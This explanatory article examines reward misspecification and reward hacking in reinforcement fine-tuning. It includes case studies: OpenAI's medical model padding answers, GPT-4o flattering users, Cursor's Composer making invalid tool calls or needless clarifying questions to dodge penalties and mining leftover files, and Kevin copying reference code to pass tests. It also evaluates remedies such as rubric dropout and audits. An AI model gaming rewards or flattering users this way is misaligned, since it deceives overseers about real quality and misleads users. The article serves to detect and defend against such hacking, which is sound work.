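Booth and colleagues then calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and measured how long it kept the agent fed. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. Only 14 did so in every layout, so 16 participants (53 per cent) had submitted a misspecified reward. Unlucky training can't explain the failures, because the check used the best possible behaviour.

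The main cause was that participants rated each situation by itself and ignored how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. Under this reward function, the behaviour that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the tenth, an average of 0.17 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, a trip there earns 9 × 0.3 on the way, about 10 × 1 while eating, and 9 × −1 on the thirsty walk back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and less if the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

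Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitted rewards, which work with one learning algorithm but not with others. They examined 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the agent was fed for about 28 of the 200 steps with the discarded reward and for 0.2 with the submitted one.

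That 68 per cent is probably too high, because an average gain of four steps in 200 was enough to count and a discarded reward had three chances to achieve it. Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment without participants. They ranked 5,196 rewards by their results under different settings of the same algorithm, and the correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical order. A customer who moves a reward to another provider or base model should therefore test it again, although a language model may be less sensitive to such changes than an agent that starts with no skills.

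### Published rewards and a way to compare them

Published rewards that researchers developed over months have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training simulated or real cars. In 13 of them, the reward encouraged driving habits as well as good outcomes. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

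Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function. One compares the function's ranking of journeys with people's preferences, and another measures how much risk the function allows. Most of the published reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example of the risk problem. A reward function gives 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10 per cent chance of a crash then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is more than staying parked earns. The same is true whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. Each of the three numbers looks reasonable, but few people would accept that risk.

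Muslimani and colleagues measure such disagreements with a coefficient that compares the reward's ranking of examples with an expert's. Without ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

In the driving example, the safe journey, the parked car, the risky drive and the crash form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as a cautious person would and reverses only the parked car and the risky drive, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

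The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. Without it, six of them did no better than chance. But the researchers simulated the expert's ranking from the task's true score. A customer has no such score and would have to rely on a person's ranking, which takes time and may contain mistakes.

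In a follow-up with real human preferences and a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The rewards of the six who saw the coefficient produced successful landings in 63 per cent of trials, against 20 per cent for the other five. The standard error of the lower figure is 20 points, which is what would result if one participant's reward always succeeded and the other four always failed. If that happened, a second successful reward would have roughly halved the difference between the groups.

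Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. A customer with a judge model could calculate the coefficient from an expert's ranking of a dozen answers, but it would cover only the kinds of answer in that sample. Muslimani and colleagues therefore took examples from agents partly trained on different rewards. Answers from the starting model alone may not include the tricks that training will later reinforce.

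### From small tasks to language models

Most of Booth's participants made a mistake that can't occur in the same form when a reward scores single answers, because there is no sequence of rewards to add up. It can still occur when a customer rewards a sequence of actions, as Amazon's service, for example, allows. The study also assumed perfect optimisation, whereas a short fine-tuning job changes a model that is already competent. And a company knows its own task better than participants can know a new puzzle after an hour.

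In other respects the customer's problem is harder. The goal in Hungry Thirsty has an exact formula, and hunger was one of the inputs to the reward. Helpful advice has no such formula, and a customer's reward may not measure the quality they want at all. Writing a rubric also involves many more decisions than choosing four numbers, and customers often know less about reinforcement learning than these participants did.

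The 53 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for customers. The studies also share several authors, so they don't independently confirm one another. They do show that experience with reinforcement learning doesn't prevent misspecification, even when a correct reward is available and takes one line to write.

### Who reported the cases

Accounts from companies concern actual language models, but none of the four cases below comes from an ordinary customer of a fine-tuning service.

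| Model | Company | Role | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, trained on medical questions | OpenAI | Provider demonstrating its own service | Text similarity, then a judge model |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Developer | Several signals, including user ratings |
| Composer | Cursor | Company training its own product model | User reactions, software tests and behaviour rules |
| Kevin | Cognition | Company training an open-weight model | Tests of correctness and speed |

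Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Cognition makes AI software engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the starting model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cognition's Kevin started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor trained the model on another company's infrastructure. Cursor still chose its own rewards and update method.

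### A rubric that OpenAI had to rewrite

The o4-mini job in OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for customers, is the closest to what a customer would do. OpenAI trained the model on 100 medical questions and tested it on 100 others. The model had to answer each with exactly one phrase, such as the name of a disease.

The first reward weighted approximate text similarity at 0.85 and exact match at 0.15. It gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 when the reference was "pituitary adenoma", although the first is a hormone deficiency and the second a tumour. The reward stagnated during training, and OpenAI concluded that the signal wasn't rich enough.

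OpenAI then used GPT-4.1 as a judge, with a rubric that added points:

| Feature of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some shared words | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the model was padding its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model gave a dose and added a second drug. OpenAI recognised this as reward hacking and advises customers to keep inspecting answers during training.

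The rubric may explain why padding raised scores. A correct synonym that shares no words with the reference scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. If the model adds more terms and one of them matches a word in the reference, the score rises to 0.85. The rubric has no penalty for extra text. The judge also received only the reference and the answer, so it could not take into account that the model was supposed to give one phrase. The Copernicus judge doesn't receive the question either.

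OpenAI had tested this judge before training. It used its o3 model in place of medical experts to check whether better answers got higher scores, and revised the rubric until they did. But the answers in that test came from the untrained model, which had not yet learned to pad. A rubric can pass such a test and still fail once training changes what the model writes.

For the next version, OpenAI included padded answers from the hacked model in its tests. The new rubric sorts answers into six levels of clinical similarity. Clinical similarity has 90 per cent of the weight, and wording has 10 per cent. The rubric also includes worked examples and deducts 0.05 if an answer omits an important word such as "acute".

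The new rubric still contains a mistake. One of its examples gives "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis", but under the rubric's own rule the score should be 0.793 because the answer omits "acute". The judge also has to calculate the similarity of the wording by itself, which language models do unreliably. It gave 0.85 to an answer that began "acute rheumatic fever" and then added the cause, but the formula gives about 0.92 if the added text doesn't change the clinical level and 0.79 if it lowers the level by one. A customer could avoid such errors by calculating the wording score in Python and using the judge only for the clinical level.

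OpenAI reports that this reward raised the average score over three rounds of answers to the test questions from 0.67 to 0.72. The same judge and rubric supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the gain doesn't show that a doctor would prefer the new answers. The earlier text-similarity score hardly improved, which OpenAI attributes to that score's emphasis on wording. OpenAI also acknowledges that some verbosity remained.

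The guide also lists how many answers fell into each of ten score bands, and these counts don't fit the reported gain. The trained model had 20 answers in the top band and 8 in the bottom one, compared with 24 and 4 for the starting model. If each answer is given the middle score of its band, the trained model's average is about three points lower than the starting model's. The counts and the reported averages probably come from different runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

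Training also raised the average number of reasoning tokens per answer from 424 to 1,820. OpenAI presents the longer reasoning as more careful. A customer would also pay for the extra tokens and wait longer for each answer, and the reward did not account for either.

### Approval from ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's best-known reward failure was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

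OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how additions that are harmless alone can combine in this way. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a user-approval signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.25 and the main signal 0.75, the candid answer totals 0.75 and the flattering one 0.675. A second signal with the same scores and weight would also be harmless if added alone. With both added, the main signal's weight falls to 0.5, and the flattering answer totals 0.75 against 0.70 for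 the candid one.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The new model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the trial results. The trial was a poor reason to overrule them, since it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

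By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so their effect hasn't been isolated. The experiments with simulated users and with Meta's heart reactions make the explanation plausible. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calls any use of thumbs-up data risky.

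### Rewards from live coding sessions

Cursor also rewards its model based on how users react, and updates it as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes two loopholes in this system.

The first problem involved the tool calls Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor initially discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Training can't directly reinforce discarded examples, but it can make them more likely indirectly. When it makes failed valid attempts less likely, the probability they lose has to go to other responses, including those with invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

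The second loophole arose because part of the reward came from edits to the user's code. Composer could avoid losing reward for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is right when a request is unclear, but the reward favoured questions even when they weren't needed, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. Penalties for wrong answers can similarly teach a weak model to say "I don't know" too often.

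In a comparison on live traffic, the trained version of Composer 1.5 produced edits that were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These improvements are useful in a product, but Cursor's description makes it likely that the reward includes the same signals. If so, the results are not an independent check on the training.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking riskier but also harder to hide, because real users complain when the model fails to do its job. They treat each hack as a bug report. This works for broken tool calls, which leave the user without a result, but GPT-4o's users initially rewarded its flattery. User reactions are a good check on failures that users notice and dislike, but a poor one on flattery or errors that surface months later.

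### Unwanted habits and leftover files

Much of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor reports that in these sessions Composer 2 also began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at one point used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor finds such omissions in the reward by watching for the habits they produce during training, and adds new rewards or penalties when those habits appear.

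Cursor also charges for effort, so that the model doesn't spend too long on easy requests. The charge is

((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5 (invented values), the first three units of effort cost 2 points. Going from 8 units to 15 also costs 2, so extra effort costs less on a long task than on a short one.

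Cursor did not divide by the standard deviation in its update, because doing so would give small penalties full-sized weights when every attempt in a group solves the problem. Customers of a closed service usually can't make that choice, so they have to be more careful with small bonuses.

Composer 2.5 found more elaborate loopholes. In one kind of exercise, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it, with software tests as the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature (its inputs and outputs) from a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents, but the announcement doesn't describe how it repaired the exercises.

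A working programmer might use the same methods, and a user might be pleased with the result. The methods count as reward hacking here because the exercise was meant to teach the model to write the feature, but the reward reinforced searching for traces of the old version. Whether behaviour serves the intended goal can therefore depend on whether the model is meant to finish this task or to learn a skill it can use on other tasks.

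Cognition ran into a simpler version of the problem when it trained a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Cognition's *Kevin-32B* describes training the model over several turns, with feedback on its code after each attempt. The accompanying paper, *Kevin* (2025), reports that the model sometimes copied the reference program into its answer instead of writing a kernel. A test that only compares outputs would accept the copy, since it produces the same outputs as the original.

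The researchers examined the model's failures and added strict rules to reject such answers. Over training on 180 tasks, the share of correct kernels rose from 56 to 82 per cent. The researchers measured this on a separate set of problems with the repaired evaluation, so it is better evidence of a real gain than a rising reward alone. However, the rules cover only the tricks that the researchers found.

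### What gets published

A reward hack becomes a published case only if someone notices it and the company chooses to describe it. The number of published cases is roughly

jobs × share with hacking × share noticed × share published

Four published cases from 1,000 jobs could be compatible with hacking rates that differ by a factor of 20, as two invented examples show. If hacking occurred in 2 per cent of jobs, and companies noticed half of those cases and published 40 per cent of the ones they noticed, there would be four published cases. There would also be four if hacking occurred in 40 per cent of jobs, and companies noticed a tenth of those cases and published a tenth of the ones they noticed.

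This selection can make hacking look either more or less common than it is. An odd trick makes a good story, so companies may describe hacking more readily than an uneventful training job. But hacking that nobody notices can't be reported, and few companies want to describe a fault they couldn't fix. GPT-4o is an exception, since millions of users had seen the problem before OpenAI explained it. In the other cases, the company had already made progress on the fault and was presenting a better model or teaching a method.

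The published repairs may also have been less successful than they look. The Cursor post reports two fixes but not how often the old tricks occurred afterward. OpenAI's guide is unusual in giving enough detail about its revised rubric for a reader to find faults that remained.

The companies also differ from most customers. In Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize describes firms like Cursor and Cognition as a small elite with specialist teams and their own computing clusters. They train for longer than most customers, which gives a model more chances to find loopholes, but they also have more staff and better tools for noticing them. An ordinary customer's model might exploit fewer loopholes, but the customer might also overlook more of the cases that occur.

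The medical example best shows what can happen in a small job. It used 100 training questions, a standard service and a rubric that OpenAI's staff had tested, and the model still learned to pad its answers. Only a provider could find out how typical that is, by counting the jobs with and without reward hacking across its customers, and none of these accounts includes such a count.

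## Trials of safeguards and the checks that providers run

Providers can see every job on their services, but the checks they describe in public do little to detect reward hacking. OpenAI runs two safety checks. When a job starts, an automated system screens the training and validation files. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it if too many examples in any category fail. The customer then gets a message naming the failed categories.

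Screening training files is less useful in reinforcement fine-tuning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the reward function determines which answers training reinforces. OpenAI's guide mentions no screening of that function. A customer could write a reward that weakens the model's refusals, and the test of the finished model protects against this better than file screening does.

The 13 categories cover hate, threats, violence, sexual content, self-harm, illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Most results of a faulty reward fall outside these categories.

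| Result of a faulty reward | Category that might catch it |
|---|---|
| Unsupported "yes" about encryption | None |
| Explanation padded with true sentences | None |
| Invented product feature | None |
| Flattery | None, unless the user's plan is itself harmful |
| Encouragement to steal | Illicit acts |
| Wrong medical advice | Advice, if it breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Malicious replies to unrelated questions | Illicit acts, violence or hate, depending on the reply |

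El and Zou's sales and social media jobs, which OpenAI accepted despite the risk of false claims, fit this pattern.

This kind of test can also miss harmful behavior that depends on a cue in the prompt. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, would probably pass if the test prompts contained no notes describing the user as gullible. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

### Choosing checkpoints by the same reward

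OpenAI saves a checkpoint each time it runs the validation questions and keeps the three with the highest mean validation reward. The customer's reward function calculates that mean, so the selection favours checkpoints whose answers the function scores too highly. In the invented figures for Copernicus, staff approval peaked at step 10 of 20 while the reward kept rising. If the platform ran the validation questions every two steps, it would keep the checkpoints from steps 16, 18 and 20 and discard the one from step 10, which had the highest staff approval.

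Chance also affects which checkpoint is selected. The token counts in OpenAI's published log imply that the validation reward at step 10 came from only 20 answers. If the scores for repeated answers to one question had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented value), the mean of 20 answers would have a standard error of about 0.07. The highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints would then look about 0.10 better than it is, on average.

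Customers can avoid relying on this selection by pausing the job. OpenAI then saves the model at that step, runs its safety screening and lets the customer use the model like any other. A customer who pauses at regular intervals can keep an early version that would have ranked low on reward.

OpenAI also stores the answers from each validation run and plots each part of a combined reward separately. If the Copernicus explanation score rose while the label score stayed flat, that would be a reason to read the explanations, because the curve alone wouldn't show whether they were better or just padded. OpenAI is phasing out graders and the evaluation and fine-tuning tools that use them, so customers who want to keep these records should save copies.

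### What Amazon and Microsoft document

Amazon's Bedrock service uses the group-relative update, according to Amazon's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. By default, Bedrock stops training when the validation results level off. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an Amazon guide on a Hong Kong college's website, describes this as protection against overfitting. Early stopping offers less protection against reward hacking, which can keep the validation reward rising after quality has peaked.

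Amazon also plots the average length of the answers and their entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Neither depends on the reward. Amazon warns that if length rises sharply along with the reward, the model may be padding its answers. A plot of length would have shown the answers growing longer in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, but it would not reveal a false assurance that is as short as a true one.

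Another Amazon guide, available as HKU SPACE's *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda for Amazon*, recommends scoring several qualities at once to keep the model from taking shortcuts. This may help, but OpenAI's medical rubric scored several features and the model still learned to pad its answers. The guide also recommends checking a judge model against human preferences before using it.

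Amazon's sample code shows why a reward function needs testing. One function scores a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. If the function can't find an answer in the required format, it looks for the word "positive" anywhere in the text, then "negative", then "neutral". It would therefore classify "The review is negative, with nothing positive in it" as "positive". An answer that mentioned all three labels would count as correct whenever the reference was "positive". Amazon advises customers to run the function on answers with known scores before training, which would expose the fault if the test included an answer like these.

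Microsoft evaluates the model on validation data at regular intervals. GinaLee (2025), a Microsoft employee, says these evaluations show the job's progress at each checkpoint. They help customers decide when to stop the job, but the scores come from the customer's own reward function.

Microsoft tells customers to check whether quality is falling while scores rise. Its suggested remedies include testing on varied real-world questions and explicitly rewarding essential steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. Rewarding a step can help when the reward function is known to have left it out.

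These Amazon and Microsoft guides don't describe a safety test like the one OpenAI runs on the finished model, but the companies may describe such tests elsewhere.

### Dropping part of the rubric

None of these providers reports a controlled trial of its advice, but researchers have tested some repairs. A stronger judge reduced false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, though using one for every training answer is expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept a cheap judge and varied the rubric instead.

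Yang and colleagues used dropout on the rubrics, randomly leaving out some of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward at every training step. If "well organised" always counts, a model can earn that credit on every question by opening with a bulleted summary. With dropout, the summary earns it only some of the time. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same subset of criteria, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by being graded on easier criteria. They always kept at least three criteria.

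On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, which the group-relative update cancels out. What changes is how much the lead varies from step to step. Before the division by the standard deviation, and if each criterion has the same independent chance f of being left out:

average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of squared leads on the separate criteria

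Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers are both 4 points ahead of their group. The first gets all 4 points from one criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of four. Under dropout both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, so it receives a less reliable training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

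The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from two other collections, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives the reference judge's average percentage score over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Model size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
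|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helps almost entirely by slowing the decline in the reference score. In the largest science model, that score peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so dropout prevented about a quarter of the loss. With dropout, the training judge still wrongly credited 29.5 per cent of the criteria, compared with 37.3 per cent without it.

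Stopping training on time would have helped more than dropout. The full-rubric science run reached 67.5 per cent at its best checkpoint, ten points above the late average with dropout. Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates that figure slightly, but the difference is large. Dropout is therefore most useful to a customer who can't tell when quality has peaked.

The gains were largest for criteria that require substance. At step 600, the largest science model trained with dropout met 55.9 per cent of the criteria asking for a comparison, against 41.9 per cent without dropout. Without dropout, its answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. All of them ran to the length limit, so a plot of answer length would have revealed the problem without a second judge.

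### How reliable the dropout results are

Yang and colleagues ran every set-up once, except the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped, which they trained twice. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric, so the three-point gain in the table comes from the first run alone. The other medical gains are smaller than the difference between these two runs, so the evidence for dropout is weak in medicine. It is stronger in science, where all six comparisons favour dropout and three of the gains exceed five points.

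The same variation makes it hard to choose how many criteria to drop. In the largest medical model, dropping 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the criteria changed the score by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points. Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent, but these differences are too small for single runs to identify the best setting.

They also tested block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, ordinary dropout removes the requirement only 25 per cent of the time, while block dropout removes it 50 per cent of the time. In training, block dropout improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across all sizes and subjects. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from comparing a block run with the weaker of the two repeated medical runs.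 In two other runs, block dropout scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout 26.2.

A third method, POW3R, gives more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. With the largest medical model, it scored 27.0, below the full rubric's 28.2, and had the highest share of false credits. Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrates training on criteria that the model is learning to game. Their single run left out two parts of the original method, so it is not strong evidence against POW3R.

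Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because the judge marks every criterion in one reading and the program then ignores some of the marks. But the customer's code needs a separate mark for each criterion and must ignore the same criteria for every answer in a group. Tinker allows this because the customer writes the training loop. The Copernicus judge returns one overall mark, so the company would first have to split its rubric into separate criteria.

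Short jobs may also end before dropout makes a difference. If the science runs used all 29,418 questions, each step involved about 1,000 answers. In that case, quality peaked after roughly 200,000 answers, 20 times as many as in OpenAI's published job.

Dropout can't fix a bad criterion or add a missing one. One medical rubric in the training data is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion favours a brief answer, but others require two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each and a numbered list of anatomical causes. With dropout, a model earns credit for the list less regularly, but it still gains by writing it.

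### Penalties for distance and length

A KL penalty is an older safeguard, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping training early. It discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones, because it measures only how far the model has moved from the starting model. It also barely restrains bad behavior that is already common in the starting model. Customers of closed services may be unable to adjust the penalty. Microsoft lists four settings specific to reinforcement fine-tuning, and KL penalty strength is not one of them.

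Amazon recommends strict length penalties if a model exploits the reward by padding its answers, but its guide includes no trial of them. The group-relative calculation gives a rough idea of their effect. Suppose four Copernicus answers all have the right label and full marks for the explanation, but their explanations are 20, 25, 60 and 120 words long. Without a penalty, they tie and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward function deducts a small amount for each word above 40, their weights become +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68. The size of the deduction doesn't affect these weights, because only length makes the answers' scores differ.

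Too large a length penalty would make the model omit necessary facts. One level of the Copernicus rubric is worth 0.25 of the explanation score, or 0.125 of the total reward. If the length penalty is capped at 0.1, a fuller explanation with a higher mark will still get more reward than a shorter one. This depends on the judge marking consistently, and it doesn't discourage short falsehoods. Penalties for wrong answers do, but they require a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer.

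A cap on output length is simpler and free, but the model can pad its answers up to the cap, as happened late in Yang and colleagues' science run.

### Changing the training prompt

Another kind of safeguard leaves the reward unchanged and tries to limit what else the model learns from exploiting it. In inoculation prompting, the customer adds a sentence to the training prompt that permits the exploit, then removes it before release. If the prompt already accounts for the cheating, training may do less to strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

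Jose and Stastny's runs, in which the prompt called cheating acceptable, support this for programming. The method adds only one sentence to the prompt, but it doesn't repair the reward, so the model may still fail at the task the customer is paying for.

The customer also has to know about the trick in advance. Someone who knows that a model can edit a test file should normally protect the file. A permissive prompt makes more sense when a flaw is hard to remove, such as a judge's bias toward confident prose.

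In recontextualization, the model answers under a prompt that discourages the trick, and training then treats those answers as replies to a prompt that permits it. This should produce fewer examples of the trick than inoculation prompting does. The customer needs control of the training loop, which Tinker gives but a service that handles both generation and training itself does not.

### An audit of the questionnaire reward

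Copernicus could find several faults in its reward before paying for any training, starting by testing it on answers that ought to score badly. The table uses the question about encryption in transit, whose correct label is "needs review". Answers A, B and D are from the earlier example. The rewards shown are what each answer would receive if the judge followed its marked examples, gave full marks to true but padded text, and gave nothing to an answer that is only a colon. The experts' ranking is invented.

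| Answer | Label | Explanation | Reward | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | needs review | Stored data encrypted; transit needs a review | 1.00 | 1 |
| E | needs review | The same, followed by a page of true policy statements | 1.00 | 2 |
| F | needs review | A single colon | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | needs review | Data encrypted in transit and at rest | 0.75 | 4 |
| G | no | Data not encrypted in transit | 0.00 | 5 |
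| D | yes | Data encrypted in transit and at rest | 0.25 | 6 |

The experts ranked F above B because an employee would immediately see that the colon needs replacing, while the false assurance in B might reach a client. They ranked D last for the same reason.

The company should run the actual judge on each answer several times. GPT-4o, the Copernicus judge, accepted some empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so F might sometimes score well above 0.50. Repeated scoring would also show how much the scores vary by chance.

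The six answers form 15 pairs. The reward ranks 12 in the same order as the experts, reverses two and ties one, so the coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues used is (12 − 2) ÷ 15, or 0.67. The other three pairs are more informative than the coefficient. A and E tie because the reward doesn't account for brevity. The reversals, B above F and D above G, both occur because the judge's instructions award half a mark for an unsupported assurance.

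Three changes would make the rewards for these pairs match the experts' ranking. The judge would give no marks for an unsupported assurance, the formula would deduct a further 0.1 when an answer contains one, and a length penalty would take 0.1 from the padded answer. The rewards, in the order of the table, would then be 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0 and −0.1. The deduction requires a separate judge to detect unsupported assurances, which adds one judge call per answer.

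Fixing one fault in a reward function can create another. If the new version penalizes some assurances but no requests for review, the model may ask for a review even when the policy answers the question. The audit therefore needs to include questions whose correct label is "yes" or "no", and overcautious answers to them. At least two experts should rank the answers separately. If they disagree, the company has to decide what it wants before it can judge the reward.

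Training can produce new kinds of answer, as OpenAI found with its medical rubric, so full agreement on a few written answers would not be enough to approve a long job. Copernicus should run a short trial, add the strangest high-scoring answers to its test set, and repeat the comparison. It should then restart training from the original model so that habits from the trial don't carry over.

### Watching the real job

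For the main job, the company would keep a second judge, from a different developer, out of training. This judge should be given the question, the policy and both fields of the answer, and decide whether staff could send the answer to a client. It should have its own instructions, since a second judge with the same rubric would also ignore brevity. The company should first check this judge's decisions against the experts'.

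The cost is manageable because the second judge scores only a sample. Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as their training judge. At that ratio, scoring 100 answers at each of five checkpoints would cost about as much as 10,000 to 12,500 training scores, roughly doubling the judging bill for a 20-step job. A customer training an open-weight model could also use the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge but can't measure anything missing from the rubric.

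The two judges needn't give the same scores, because the check compares only whether each score rises or falls over time. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. A judge whose errors change as the answers get longer could still cause a false warning, so the company should read some answers before acting on a warning.

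Copernicus would pause at each checkpoint, save the model and compare the reward with the second judge's approval. If the reward rises while approval falls, it should stop and use an earlier checkpoint. With a small sample, the fall could be chance. A fall from 80% acceptable answers to 70% is only about 1.6 standard errors with 100 answers at each checkpoint, but about 3.3 with 400.

Searching the logs for the exact step where hacking began is less useful in a short job. The detection agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built was off by 20 steps on average, and OpenAI's published job lasted only 20 steps. General coding agents also found hacking in all six of the researchers' runs, but their estimates of when it began were less accurate. Copernicus could instead ask such an agent to compare the first and last checkpoints and list what has changed.

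People should read answers as well. If 5 per cent of answers exploit a flaw, a random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent do, the chance drops to 39 per cent. Adding the highest-scoring answers to the sample raises the chance, because answers that exploit a flaw should be more common among them.

Before release, Copernicus should test the original and trained models on the same set of prompts, none of them taken from the questionnaire. The set should include requests that the model ought to refuse, requests for ordinary advice, and questions that depend on information the model doesn't have. If the company plans to put client profiles in its prompts, it should test with and without them. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers, it needs about 300 answers of the relevant kind.

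If these tests show that the model has become worse in general, the simplest remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Further training on good examples may also work, but Copernicus would then have to repeat the questionnaire tests, because the original fault can remain after this training.
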